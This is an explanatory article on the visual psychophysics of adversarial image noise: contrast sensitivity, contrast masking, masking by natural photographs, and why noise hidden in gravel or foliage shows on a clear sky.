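Shao and colleagues also studied networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. Perturbations made to fool the more robust networks had less of their power in the finest octave and more in the octave below it. At 60 pixels per degree, these octaves are about 15–30 cpd and 7.5–15 cpd, and the eye is more sensitive to the lower one. Adversarial training also shifts perturbations towards low frequencies, according to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023). So noise aimed at a robust network may be easier to see than noise of the same size aimed at an ordinary one.

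Taking the sign of the gradient changes the spectrum again. Where the gradient varies smoothly between positive and negative, this turns it into hard-edged blocks, much as a smooth grating becomes a square wave. Maiya and colleagues note that this moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. But the coarse pattern remains, and by Campbell and Robson's arithmetic its main component is 27% stronger than that of a smooth pattern with the same maximum change.

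A single fast-gradient-sign step adds more fine grain than an iterated attack. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) compared the two on one photograph of peppers, with changes limited to 16 levels, using a statistic that responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The single-step attack raised the statistic to between four and five times its clean-image value, while projected gradient descent, the iterated attack, only about doubled it. The iterated attack fooled the network with smaller changes at some pixels.

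Attackers can also choose the scale of the noise. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that attacks on a model that processes both images and text worked about equally well whether they were confined to low or to high frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) creates perturbations by changing a compressed representation of the image. These perturbations stay close to zero frequency, whereas ordinary pixel attacks spread their energy to finer scales.

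The white-noise example is therefore only a starting point for a real attack, but moderate departures from white noise have a limited effect on contrast. Contrast grows with the square root of energy, so an attack with twice as much energy as white noise between 4 and 8 cpd raises the RMS contrast there from 2.8% to 3.9%.

### Noise that is already visible

The CSF predicts whether people will see a pattern, but it poorly predicts how strong a clearly visible pattern looks. Georgeson and Sullivan (1975) asked observers to adjust gratings until they appeared to have the same contrast as a reference grating. According to Hammou and colleagues, the reference was at 5 cpd and the others ranged from 0.25 to 25 cpd. Well above threshold, gratings looked equally strong when their physical contrasts were about equal, even if their thresholds were far apart, an effect called contrast constancy. *Unaltered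 Perception of Suprathreshold Contrast in Early Glaucoma Despite Sensitivity Loss* found the same effect in people with healthy eyes, and found that the apparent contrast of visible patterns stayed nearly normal even where glaucoma had raised the detection threshold.

Fine noise therefore gives an attacker a large advantage only near its visibility threshold. At 8 levels, most of the grain above 16 cpd is probably too faint to see. At 32 levels on mid-grey, the total RMS contrast is about 50%, and a channel that picks up a quarter of the energy above 16 cpd receives about 22%. That is more than twice the threshold estimated above, so the grain is visible. As its contrast rises further, it should look almost as strong as coarser noise of equal contrast. A formula that only weights noise by the CSF would underestimate how bad the grain looks. Hammou and colleagues tested 34 image and video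 quality metrics, including several visual difference predictors, and found that they generally failed to reproduce contrast constancy.

Contrast constancy may depend partly on how people compare patterns. Smith, in *Contrast constancy revisited*, used pairs of gratings so close in frequency that observers could not tell them apart. The contrast matches then followed an inverted U like that of the CSF. One possible explanation is that observers compensate for scale when they can see that one pattern is finer. If so, fine noise may look weaker, and matching it to much coarser noise would hide the difference.

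The brightness of the background also affects how strong a pattern looks. In *Suprathreshold contrast matching between different luminance*, observers compared patterns on various backgrounds with a reference on a background of 200 candelas per square metre. Equal contrasts looked about equal on backgrounds of 20 candelas per square metre or more, which is about pixel level 85 on the office monitor described earlier. On darker backgrounds, a pattern needed much more contrast to match the reference. The effect was greatest for coarse, low-contrast patterns, so even the mottling that makes weak noise visible in a bright sky should look fainter in shadows at the same contrast.

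## Why does texture hide noise that a flat sky reveals?

Gravel already contains a lot of contrast, which makes added noise harder to see. Vision researchers call this contrast masking. The pattern already in the image, called the masker, raises the detection threshold of a pattern added in the same place. Texture masking is the same effect when the masker is irregular detail such as gravel or foliage. The contrast sensitivity function can't predict this effect because it describes patterns on a uniform background, which a clear sky approximates.

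### Legge and Foley's experiment

Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, measured how strongly one striped grating hides another. Observers had to detect a signal grating of 2 cycles per degree (cpd) while a second grating, the masker, appeared in the same place. The masker had one of seven spatial frequencies from 1 to 4 cpd, all within an octave of the signal's, and one of 11 contrasts, which doubled at each step from 0.05% to 51.2%.

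In each trial, the screen showed two patterns for a fifth of a second each. Both contained the masker, and one also contained the signal. The observer had to choose which one. The computer lowered the signal's contrast after three correct answers at the same contrast and raised it after a mistake. This procedure settles at the contrast where observers are right 79% of the time. Because both patterns contained the masker, observers had to notice what the signal added to it, much as someone would when comparing an attacked photograph with the clean original.

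Three practised observers viewed gratings that were either 6 degrees wide or 0.75 degrees wide. The narrow gratings fitted one and a half cycles of the signal. The narrow-field tests omitted the faintest masker. Without a masker, the average threshold was 0.29% in the wide field and 0.50% in the narrow one.

A faint masker made the signal easier to see. In the wide field, a 2 cpd masker with a contrast of 0.4%, barely above its own threshold, lowered the signal's threshold by a factor of about two and a half. Stronger maskers raised the threshold, to about 4.5% at the highest masker contrast, or 15 times the unmasked value. A graph of threshold against masker contrast dips and then rises like the bowl and handle of a ladle, so researchers call it a dipper function.

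Along the handle, the threshold follows a power law. In the wide field, Legge and Foley fitted it with

C_t = [k(f) · C]^0.62

where C_t is the signal's threshold contrast, C is the masker's contrast, both as fractions, and k(f) describes how effective a masker of frequency f is. For a masker at 51.2%, their values of k give a threshold of about 4.9% if the masker is at 2 cpd, 2.5% if it is at 4 cpd and 1.6% if it is at 1 cpd. So a strong masker a whole octave away still raised the threshold at least fivefold, and a finer masker was more effective than a coarser one.

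The dip was much more selective for frequency. In the wide field, it shrank greatly when the masker's frequency differed from the signal's by half an octave. In the narrow field, it extended over the whole range of masker frequencies, partly because a grating cut down to one or two cycles contains a wide spread of frequencies. Faint texture is therefore unlikely to make adversarial noise much easier to see over a large area, because the two would have to match closely.

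A wider field made faint patterns easier to detect, but width made very little difference once the masker's contrast exceeded about 6.4%. A large area of strong texture therefore doesn't seem to help the viewer detect noise the way a wide sky does.

### How steeply does the threshold rise?

Legge (1981), in *A power law for contrast discrimination*, found that the threshold for a signal rose less than in proportion to the contrast of a masker of the same frequency. The threshold followed a power law with an average exponent of 0.59 at 2 cycles per degree and 0.68 at 8, whereas Weber's law predicts an exponent of 1. Two observers did the task under five conditions, including steady maskers, briefly flashed maskers and four minutes of looking at a grating beforehand, and Weber's law failed in all five.

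A tenfold increase in texture contrast raises the threshold for detecting noise about fourfold with an exponent of 0.6, fivefold with 0.7, and tenfold under Weber's law, where the exponent is 1. With the lower exponents, stronger texture still hides more noise, but the amount it can hide grows more slowly than the texture's contrast.

Earlier results varied more. Legge cites exponents of 0.47 at 2 cpd and 0.69 at 10 cpd from one laboratory, but also several reports of Weber's law. Kulikowski and Gorea (1978) found an exponent of 1.0 at 7.5 cpd after the observer had adapted to the grating, while Legge's very similar condition at 8 cpd gave 0.65 and 0.64. According to Solomon's *The History of Dipper Functions* (2009), Legge suspected that the higher value came from letting observers adjust the contrast themselves. This is not very convincing, because Legge tried both adjustment and forced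 choice and got almost the same exponents.

Small patches seem to come closer to Weber's law. *Contrast discrimination in peripheral vision* (Legge and Kersten, 1987) reported average exponents of 0.83 and 0.90 for two observers, using 2 cpd patches that faded out at the edges. Legge and Kersten also tested patches up to 20 degrees from the centre of gaze. When they divided both the masker contrast and the threshold by the unmasked threshold at each position, all the results fell on the same dipper-shaped curve.

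Strong maskers also reduce the advantage of looking directly at a pattern. At the rate of decline that Legge and Kersten fitted for one observer, the threshold 20 degrees from the center of gaze was about four times the central threshold without a masker, and about 1.5 times with a masker at 48% contrast. A viewer who looks away from a noisy sky may therefore stop seeing the noise, while looking away from gravel makes less difference to noise of this scale.

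The power law can break down at very high contrast. McIlhagga (2021), in *Classification images for contrast discrimination*, tested three observers with 1 cpd gratings. On average, their thresholds rose up to a masker contrast of 50% but fell at 75%. McIlhagga also added random noise to the gratings and checked which parts of it affected the answers. As contrast rose, observers relied more on the dark stripes, and at 75% they almost ignored the bright ones. So the power law could overestimate how much noise a coarse texture with nearly black gaps hides.

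### How a masker raises the threshold

Legge and Foley explained the dipper with a model of a single filter, standing for a group of nerve cells that respond to patterns of about 2 cpd. The filter's output then passes through a function that determines the strength of the response:

F(r) = 45 · r^2.4 / (r² + 0.0075²)

For a 2 cpd grating, r is its contrast as a fraction. At very low contrast, the constant 0.0075² dominates the denominator, so the response grows roughly as r^2.4 and gets steeper as contrast increases. At high contrast, r² dominates the denominator and cancels most of the numerator, so the response grows only as r^0.4 and each extra bit of contrast adds less to it.

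The model adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to each response, and the observer chooses the presentation with the larger result. For the observer to be correct 79% of the time, the average response to masker plus signal must exceed the average response to the masker alone by 1.14. The table shows how much contrast the signal needs to produce that difference, calculated for a single filter.

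| Masker contrast | Response to masker alone | Signal contrast needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.41% |
| 0.4% | 1.1 | 0.19% |
| 3% | 10.4 | 0.70% |
| 10% | 17.8 | 1.6% |
| 30% | 27.8 | 3.2% |
| 51.2% | 34.4 | 4.3% |

The threshold dips because a faint masker moves the response onto the steep part of the curve, where a small addition has a large effect. It then rises as a stronger masker moves the response onto the flatter part. The exponent follows from the same formula. When the response grows as C^0.4, its slope falls as C^−0.6, so the extra contrast needed for a fixed increase in response grows as C^0.6.

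The unmasked threshold in the table is somewhat higher than the measured 0.29% because the calculation uses one filter, whereas the full model combines many across the field at low contrast. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains that the curve needs two parts because no single power function can produce both the dip and the rise if the random variation is the same at every contrast.

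### Division by the activity of neighbours

A masking grating at right angles to the signal raises the threshold even though it barely stimulates the filter that detects the signal. Legge and Foley's formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that a masker acts only by stimulating that filter. Foley (1994) therefore proposed that the masker also inhibits the filter through other nerve cells. Foley et al. (2007) later wrote that masking depends on this inhibition, which responds to a broader range of patterns than the filter does.

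Watson and Solomon (1997), in *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, turned the idea into a program that accepts any pair of images. It works in five steps:

1. A filter weakens each spatial frequency according to the eye's sensitivity to it.
2. A bank of filters splits the image by spatial frequency, orientation and position.
3. The program raises each filter's output t to a power p, which makes the response accelerate.
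4. It divides the result by a constant plus the pooled activity of neighbouring filters.
5. It compares the responses to the two images and combines the differences into one number, which is 1 at threshold.

For each filter, the response after division is

R = t^p / (b^q + Σ h · t^q)

where b is a constant that sets the contrast at which the response starts to flatten, h is the weight given to each neighbour, and the sum includes the filter itself. Researchers call the division contrast gain control. It lets a nerve cell with a limited firing range respond to a wide range of contrasts, much as a camera reduces its exposure in bright light.

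A masker with the same orientation as the signal increases both the numerator and the denominator. When the masker is faint, the numerator's accelerating growth has the larger effect and produces the dip in threshold. When the masker is strong, the denominator grows almost as fast as the numerator, and the response flattens. A masker at right angles to the signal mainly increases the denominator, so it raises the threshold without producing a dip.

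Watson and Solomon fitted the model to 88 thresholds from each of two observers in an earlier experiment by Foley and Boynton. They fixed q at 2, and the best value of p was about 2.3 for both observers. At high contrast the response therefore grows as C^0.3, which implies that the threshold rises as C^0.7. The model's typical error was 1.7 decibels for one observer and 2.0 for the other, smaller than the typical difference between the two observers.

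In the fitted model, inhibition came from nearly all orientations, but only from positions within roughly one or two cycles of the pattern. Gravel would therefore mask noise well, because it has edges in every direction and fills the area the noise occupies. A striped shirt would best mask noise with stripes of similar orientation, but it would also hide some noise at other orientations.

The exact size of the pool is less certain. The patterns in that experiment appeared for only 33 milliseconds, and Watson and Solomon mention later data at 100 milliseconds in which masking spread less across orientations. People usually look at photographs for much longer. *Steady-state measures of visual suppression* also reports abundant evidence that inhibition depends on both orientation and spatial frequency. As for position, Foley et al. cite experiments in which the part of the masker beyond the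 signal strongly affected masking, and they find no model of that effect completely satisfactory.

The dipper has rival explanations. Observers looking for a very faint pattern may attend to many irrelevant filters, and a visible masker could produce the dip by helping them find the relevant ones. The rise could occur even without flattening responses if random variation in the nervous system grows with contrast. Solomon describes the choice between growing variation and flattening responses as unresolved. *Contrast Gain Control in Plaid Pattern Detection* argues for divisive inhibition because the alternatives explain only some of the findings.

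Solomon also shows that the dip can depend on how researchers plot the data. With Legge and Foley's 0.4% masker, observers could detect a signal of about 0.12%, compared with 0.29% on a blank field. But energy is proportional to squared contrast, so going from 0.4% to 0.52% adds slightly more energy than a 0.29% grating has alone. The dip therefore disappears when researchers plot added energy instead of added contrast. The change of plot does not affect the rise at high contrast, which hides noise in gravel.

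### When the masker is irregular

Gravel has no regular stripes, so experiments with random noise as the masker may be a better guide. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, measured how well people detected a 2 cpd grating in flickering noise. The energy of the grating at threshold rose in a straight line with the strength of the noise:

E = k · (N + N_eq)

E is proportional to the grating's squared contrast, N is proportional to the squared RMS contrast of the noise, and N_eq represents random variation inside the observer's visual system. The external noise hardly affects the threshold when N is much smaller than N_eq, but when N is much larger, the threshold contrast rises in proportion to the noise contrast.

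So Weber's law holds when the masker is noise, and the threshold does not dip. In the same experiment, a faint regular grating on an otherwise blank screen roughly halved the threshold, so a dip was detectable with that equipment and those observers. Readers can see the effect in a picture in Allard, Faubert and Pelli's *Using Noise to Characterize Vision*, where noise gets stronger from left to right. The edge of the visible part of a grating stays level until the noise becomes visible, then climbs with a slope of 1.

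Legge explains that random noise causes errors before the response flattens. The two presentations contain different random fluctuations, so the observer must decide whether a difference comes from the signal or from chance. Flattening shrinks both kinds of difference together, so only the signal-to-noise ratio matters. Random noise also doesn't reliably strengthen the signal as a matching grating does, which removes the usual cause of the dip. Some models still predict that very weak noise can make a faint pattern slightly easier to detect, according to *Modelling contrast discrimination data suggest both the pedestal effect and stochastic resonance* (2008).

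Noise can also raise thresholds through inhibition. Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, point out that most of the energy in broadband noise falls outside the range of the filter that detects the signal. This energy stimulates other filters, which inhibit the detecting filter. Watson and Solomon likewise expected many cases of masking to involve both inhibition and confusion with random detail.

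Which effect dominates in a photograph probably depends on whether the viewer can compare it with a clean copy. Someone who flips between the clean picture and the attacked one sees the same gravel twice, as Legge and Foley's observers saw the same masker twice, so an exponent between 0.6 and 0.7 is a reasonable guess. Someone who sees only the attacked picture doesn't know exactly how the gravel looked before, and may take the noise for part of it. The threshold could then rise more steeply, closer to Weber's law.

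### Grey gravel hides colour poorly

In experiments with striped gratings, colour contrast strongly masks luminance patterns, but luminance contrast hardly masks colour patterns. The effect does not depend on whether the coloured stripes line up with the light and dark ones, so it can't come from interactions at individual points in the image.

Other experiments tested colour detection with many kinds of luminance maskers, including crossed gratings, random noise and rings. Kim and Mullen (2016) report that researchers, among them Switkes, Bradley and De Valois (1988), attribute the results to an interaction between separate colour and luminance mechanisms, rather than to one mechanism that adds the two kinds of contrast.

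Grey gravel hides adversarial noise less completely than the luminance experiments suggest. An ordinary gradient attack changes red, green and blue separately, and the gravel can mask the resulting changes in brightness without doing much to mask the changes in colour. The coarser colour noise could therefore remain visible, while the finest is hard to see anywhere because colour vision is not sharp enough. A bed of mixed flowers should mask luminance noise better than its brightness pattern alone would suggest, because its colour contrast also helps.

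### A worked example: sky and gravel

The following calculation is illustrative, because it treats gravel as if it were a grating. Suppose that the threshold on a flat field is 1%, and that the gravel has a contrast of 30% at about the same scale as the noise. If the threshold starts to rise when the masker reaches 1%, and the exponent is 0.6, then

threshold on gravel = 1% × (30% / 1%)^0.6 ≈ 7.7%

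At 60 pixels per degree, random luminance noise of 8 levels on mid-grey has an RMS contrast of about 1.4% between 2 and 4 cycles per degree and 2.8% between 4 and 8. Both figures are above the detection threshold on the sky, so the noise is visible there, but they are well below the threshold on gravel, where the same noise is hidden.

The earlier correction for orientation brings the noise on the sky closer to threshold. In RMS terms, the coarser noise is then just at threshold and the finer noise is at twice the threshold. On gravel, the correction would put both even further below threshold.

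The simple formula probably overstates the masking, because it ignores the dip, which delays the rise. Legge and Kersten's finding that dippers coincide after scaling provides a check. In this example, the masker's contrast is 30 times the flat-field threshold. For Legge and Foley's observers, a masker at 30 times their threshold had a contrast of about 9%, and under their power law the signal's threshold there is between five and six times the unmasked value. The threshold on gravel would then be just under 6% rather than 7.7%, still about twice the contrast of the stronger noise band.

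The choice of exponent and masker contrast matters more, as the same formula shows:

| Masker contrast | Exponent 0.6 | Exponent 0.7 | Weber's law (exponent 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.7% | 10.8% | 30% |

Texture with a contrast of only 10% would still hide both noise bands at any of these exponents. At 3% contrast, the noise between 4 and 8 cpd would be visible with an exponent of 0.6 or 0.7, but just below threshold under Weber's law.

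By the same rough calculation, gravel could hide a much larger change than the sky. Counting only the noise between 4 and 8 cpd, a change would reach the 1% threshold on the sky at about 3 levels and the 7.7% threshold on gravel at about 22 levels. Noise in other bands could become visible with a smaller change, and photographs need their own measurements because their texture mixes many scales and orientations.

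The scale of the texture matters as much as its contrast. At 60 pixels per degree, pebbles roughly 4 to 15 pixels across match the noise between 2 and 8 cpd, so they would mask it well. A large, smooth boulder may have strong contrast at its outline but very little on its face, where noise would be almost as easy to see as on the sky.

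## Do laboratory masking laws hold in photographs?

The sky-and-gravel estimate used a masking law derived from experiments with striped gratings. Several laboratories have repeated masking experiments with photographs as the masker, where contrast varies from place to place and viewers often recognise what they see. The laws mostly hold, but the threshold depends on more than contrast.

### How steeply the threshold rises

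In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk added random noise, which resembles adversarial noise, to greyscale photographs. The noise was strongest near the centre and faded outwards. There were thirteen observers, though not all of them saw every picture. The observers viewed each picture with and without the noise and picked the noisy version, with no time limit. Another clean copy stayed on the screen throughout.

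Winkler and Süsstrunk measured texture as the standard deviation of pixel values within small squares. The noise threshold rose as a power of this measure, with an exponent of 0.74 for white noise over a small area and 0.67 over a larger one. These values agree well with the 0.6 to 0.7 found in grating experiments. The noise was easier to see on a plain grey image than on any photograph. The test set contained few strongly textured pictures, though, and a few more could have changed the exponents.

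Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017), in *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, tested detection without a clean copy for comparison. They cut 1,204 photographs into millions of patches 0.8 degrees wide and sorted them into ten levels each of luminance, RMS contrast and similarity to the target. Similarity measures how closely the patch and the target match in how much of each spatial frequency and orientation they contain, regardless of where the light and dark stripes fall. The targets were a small 4 cpd grating and a plaid made of two crossed gratings.

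In each trial, one of three observers saw a single patch, surrounded by more of the photograph, for a quarter of a second and reported whether the patch contained the target. No background appeared twice in the main experiment, so the observers could not learn what a patch looked like without the target.

The smallest visible target amplitude, in units of luminance, rose roughly in a straight line with each property when the other two stayed fixed. To explain this, Sebastian and colleagues simulated an observer that multiplies each patch by a template of the target and adds up the result. Even without a target, the total varies from patch to patch, and a target has to stand out from that variation. The variation grew almost exactly as the product of luminance, contrast minus a small constant, and similarity minus another small constant. Human thresholds followed the same pattern, with a correlation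 of 0.98, but were about 2.8 times as high. Combining their fitted numbers gives

threshold amplitude ≈ 3.9 · L · (C − 0.015) · (S − 0.071)

where L is the luminance of the patch as a fraction of the photograph's maximum, C its RMS contrast and S its similarity to the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by L turns the amplitude into a contrast. For a grating on a patch of middling similarity (0.25), the threshold contrast is about 3% when the texture has an RMS contrast of 6%, 7% when it has 12%, and 19% when it has 29%.

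Weber's law roughly holds when the viewer has no clean copy, and the exponent drops to about 0.7 when a clean copy is on the screen. Experiments with gratings and random noise suggested there would be such a difference. The gravel estimate used a masker of 30% contrast, which for a grating is an RMS contrast of 21%. The formula gives a threshold of about 14% at that value, while the power law with an exponent of 0.6 gives 7.7%. The small target and short viewing time probably explain some of this difference.

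The formula does not extend to nearly uniform regions such as a clear sky. It gives a threshold of zero at an RMS contrast of 1.5%, but people need some contrast to see a pattern even on a blank field. Sebastian and colleagues note that a model of human vision would also need a constant amount of neural noise. The image patches they tested had contrasts of at least 5%. They also varied only one property at a time when measuring human thresholds, and had only pilot data on whether the three effects multiply. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* (Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler, 2023) reports that a later experiment confirmed that they do.

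In another experiment, Sebastian and colleagues mixed patches of different contrast and similarity at random instead of testing one kind at a time. People's accuracy hardly changed, although the simple template observer would have done worse, because no single cut-off suits both smooth and busy patches. Dividing each response by the patch's luminance, contrast and similarity solves this problem, and is a form of the gain control that explains masking by gratings. Sebastian and colleagues argue that the visual system evolved this division because natural backgrounds keep changing, and that it still operates in the laboratory when the background stays the same. That would explain why a fixed grating masks anything at all, but threshold measurements can't show how the mechanism evolved.

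### Predicting the threshold at one spot

Alam, Vilankar and colleagues (2014), in *Local masking in natural images*, mapped detection thresholds across 30 photographs. They divided the photographs into patches of 85 by 85 pixels, or 1.9 degrees, and added noise filtered to leave mostly vertical stripes at 3.7 cpd. Observers had to pick the patch with the noise from three alternatives. The resulting masking map for each photograph gives the RMS contrast at which the noise became detectable at each position.

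Thresholds appeared to depend on the patch's complexity, fineness of texture, sharpness and overall luminance, but no single measurement predicted them well. Sharpness was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.7, which accounts for about half the variance. No other simple feature had a correlation above 0.52, which accounts for about 27%.

This doesn't contradict the straight lines in the later study, because Sebastian and colleagues changed one property while holding the others fixed, and in ordinary photographs they all change together. In their formula, the grating's threshold at the same contrast is about 3.5 times higher on the most similar backgrounds they tested than on the least similar, so a prediction from contrast alone could be wrong by a large factor.

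A gain control model did better. In Alam and colleagues' study, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.79 with the measured thresholds. A version in the dissertation *Visual masking in natural scenes* reached 0.83, with a typical error of 5.2 decibels, a factor of 1.8. On laboratory patterns, Watson and Solomon's model had an error of at most 2 decibels, a factor of about 1.25. If a model that is typically off by a factor of 1.8 predicts a limit of 8 levels for a patch, the true limit could easily be 5 or 14.

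In *A modular image-computable psychophysical spatial vision model*, Reichert and Wichmann describe a model that Schütt and Wichmann implemented in 2017. It accounts for masking by both gratings and natural images, as well as the detection of patterns on blank fields.

*Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* measured thresholds for a similar pattern added to the two colour channels of photographs. Thresholds correlated fairly well with variance, entropy (a measure of disorder) and edge density, so busy regions seem to hide colour noise too, although grey gratings hardly mask colour. Brightness and colour often vary in the same places in a photograph, so the correlation doesn't establish which of them masks the noise.

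### When similarity makes a pattern easier to see

In *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, Rideaux, West and colleagues (2022) found that a pattern that follows the lines of a photograph is easier to find than one that cuts across them. If similarity raises thresholds, it should be harder to find.

Their targets were small edge-like blobs, light on one side and dark on the other. A program found the strongest edges in a photograph and made blobs that matched them in position, orientation and which side was light. It then added the blobs either to that photograph, where they lined up with its edges, or to a different one, where they mostly did not. Each trial showed two different photographs, 2 degrees wide, on either side of the fixation point, and the observer chose the one with blobs. Three of the researchers served as observers and did 2,000 trials each, at home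 during a lockdown.

All three detected aligned blobs more often than misaligned ones. The advantage remained even when Rideaux and colleagues restricted the comparison to aligned trials with low similarity scores and misaligned trials with high ones.

A second experiment, in the laboratory, showed why. Swapping the light and dark sides of the aligned blobs left their similarity scores almost unchanged, at about 0.7, but accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. A blob that matches an edge strengthens it, and people notice the unusually high contrast. The reversed blob weakens the edge, and people have little reason to suspect an edge that is slightly faint.

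That explanation is incomplete. Rideaux and colleagues built a model that picks the photograph with the more extreme luminance and contrast. It reproduced the advantage of aligned blobs, but with reversed blobs it chose the wrong photograph more than half the time, while people performed at chance. People must therefore have used some other cue as well.

Zhang and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2017 study, then tested both kinds of similarity in the earlier task. They kept the grating-like target at the centre of each patch and chose natural backgrounds whose stripes either reinforced or opposed it. Both findings held. The target became easier to see as its light and dark stripes lined up better with the background's, with thresholds falling by a factor of about two. But thresholds were higher when the background contained more of the target's frequencies and orientation, so similar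 content still masked the target.

A simple template observer doesn't predict the second effect. A background that reinforces the target harms its performance as much as one that opposes it, because both add variation to the total. Zhang and colleagues found that people are unsure of a target's position by a few minutes of arc, or several pixels at 60 pixels per degree. An observer with that uncertainty checks several positions and responds to the strongest match. Background stripes in step with the target keep the strongest match at the right place, and stripes out of step move it elsewhere. With this uncertainty added, the model predicted an effect in the right direction but too large, about 16 decibels instead of 6 or 7.

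The Queensland task had far more uncertainty than the Texas one, because the blobs could be anywhere in either picture rather than in a fixed position. Rideaux and colleagues also used photographs of objects and placed blobs on the strongest edges, while the Texas laboratory used outdoor scenes. Similarity scores were about twice as high in the Queensland study, so masking by similarity might hold only at lower values. Rideaux and colleagues knew of no systematic comparison of detection on objects and on textures. It is also unclear how the match in light and dark combines with luminance and contrast.

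Adversarial noise strengthens some details of a photograph and weakens others. People who see only the attacked picture are probably more likely to notice the strengthened details than the weakened ones. Someone who flips between the clean and attacked pictures would see both kinds of change.

### Fine noise loses much of its advantage

On a flat field, people need much more contrast to see fine patterns than coarse ones. Masking shrinks this difference, and vision researchers call the effect a flattening of the CSF. The power law shows how it arises. If T₀ is the unmasked threshold and C the masker's contrast at the same scale, the masked threshold with an exponent of 0.6 is

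T = T₀^0.4 · C^0.6

Campbell and Robson's measurements imply that the unmasked threshold at 24 cpd is about 13 times the threshold at 8 cpd. With a strong masker of equal contrast at both scales, the ratio drops to 13^0.4, or 2.8. Under Weber's law, the two thresholds would be equal. A weaker masker also narrows the gap, because it raises the threshold at 8 cpd but is too faint to affect the one at 24 cpd.

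HDR-VDP, a visual difference predictor like ColorVideoVDP, has a set of measurements called *CSF flattening due to the masking signal*, made to demonstrate the effect in a real picture. Observers looked for Gabor patches of 4, 6, 8 and 16 cpd on three parts of a portrait: the hair, with almost no masking; the face, with moderate masking; and a band with strong masking. They saw four versions of the picture side by side and had to find the one with the patch.

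Flattening means that sensitivity falls less steeply from 4 to 16 cpd on the band than on the hair. But HDR-VDP notes that luminance also varied greatly across the three regions, and the hair caused little masking because its pixels were clipped to black. Dim light reduces sensitivity to fine patterns most, so the hair's curve should be steeper than the band's even if neither region caused masking.

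The noise experiment by Winkler and Süsstrunk gives evidence that doesn't depend on black hair. The threshold rose as the 0.69 power of image texture for noise between 5 and 10 cpd, but only as the 0.46 power for noise between 10 and 20 cpd. If texture becomes ten times as strong at both scales, the first threshold rises by a factor of 4.9 and the second by a factor of 2.9, which brings them closer together.

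Video seems to flatten the curve further. *Measurement and analysis of natural video masked dynamic discrete cosine transform noise* found that natural video weakened the relationship between an artefact's spatial frequency and its threshold, and sometimes reversed it.

An attacker therefore gains most from finer noise on smooth surfaces, and less on gravel, where coarse noise is already hard to see.

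### Why an edge hides less than gravel

The outline of a roof against the sky can have as much contrast as gravel, yet noise is easier to see beside the outline than in the gravel. In *Pattern Masking Estimation in Image with Structural Uncertainty*, Wu, Lin and colleagues criticise models that use only luminance contrast for setting the visibility threshold too high at edges and too low in texture.

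Their explanation is that the brain continually predicts the orderly parts of a scene. A viewer can anticipate how a straight edge or a row of bricks will continue, so a speck that breaks the line stands out. In gravel, the same speck is just another irregularity. According to Winkler and Süsstrunk, Watson and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 1997 under the name entropy masking. In this account, masking by an irregular pattern differs from masking by a grating mainly because the observer is less familiar with the irregular pattern.

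Wu and colleagues turn the idea into a score. Their program predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps the prediction error. It then records which of the eight pixels around each point are brighter or darker, and calculates how varied these patterns are in the surrounding region (for example, 21 by 21 pixels). Two orderly test images scored 0, while two disorderly ones scored 1.69 and 3.19. The higher the score, the more the program raises the threshold above what contrast alone would give. Some JND maps now use this approach.

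The way contrast is spread across the image may also be part of the reason, along with prediction by the brain. An edge concentrates its contrast along a thin line, with smooth surfaces on both sides, while gravel spreads contrast over the whole area. In the gain control model fitted to gratings, inhibition comes only from nearby positions, so noise a short distance from the edge would escape most of the masking. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that supports this account. Among natural backgrounds with equal luminance, contrast and similarity, targets were easier to detect when luminance and contrast varied more within the target's area.

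Noise also seems to be easier to detect in patches with recognisable structures than you would expect from their contrast. When *Visual masking in natural scenes* added a term for such patches to its model, the correlation between predicted and measured thresholds rose from 0.68 to 0.77 for a photograph of geckos. For two other photographs, it rose from 0.58 to 0.63 and from 0.85 to 0.87.

A brick wall should hide noise better than a single edge but not as well as gravel. It has contrast over much of its surface, but its lines are predictable and run in only two directions.

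### Noise spread over a whole photograph

An ordinary attack adds noise to the entire image, and a viewer needs to find it in only one place. Observers told Winkler and Süsstrunk that they looked for spots where the noise was easiest to see. The researchers therefore searched the central part of each photograph for the square with the least variation, and used the amount of variation in that square to predict the threshold. Its correlation with the threshold for white noise was 0.95 for the smaller area of noise and 0.93 for the larger. The energy of the whole picture did not usefully predict the threshold.

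Doubling the width of the noisy area quadrupled the noise energy in the picture, but observers then needed more total energy to detect the noise. The extra noise would have helped them if they had combined the evidence from the whole area efficiently. Winkler and Süsstrunk concluded that people base the decision on small regions and that most of the added energy does not help them detect the noise.

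Squares of about 9 by 9 pixels and larger gave the best predictions. The screen had 30 pixels per degree, so 9 pixels covered 0.3 degrees, which would be about 18 pixels on a screen with 60 pixels per degree. A 0.3-degree patch of sky between branches could reveal noise that the leaves hide.

If an attack has the same limit for every pixel, whether its noise is visible therefore depends more on the smoothest region than on the average amount of texture. In the rough calculation for noise between 4 and 8 cpd, a change became visible at about 3 levels on sky and 22 on gravel. In a photograph with both, noise of equal strength everywhere has to stay below about 3 levels to be invisible, even if gravel fills nine-tenths of the picture.

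Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers had unlimited time and a clean copy for comparison, whereas people who glance at a picture may never look at its smoothest spot. In the Queensland experiments, observers had to search two briefly shown photographs, and their thresholds were about ten times those of Sebastian and colleagues' observers, who knew exactly where to look. The targets and backgrounds also differed, so searching explains only part of the gap. Noise that covers the whole image also takes less searching than a few blobs.

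## How do computer models predict which changes people will see?

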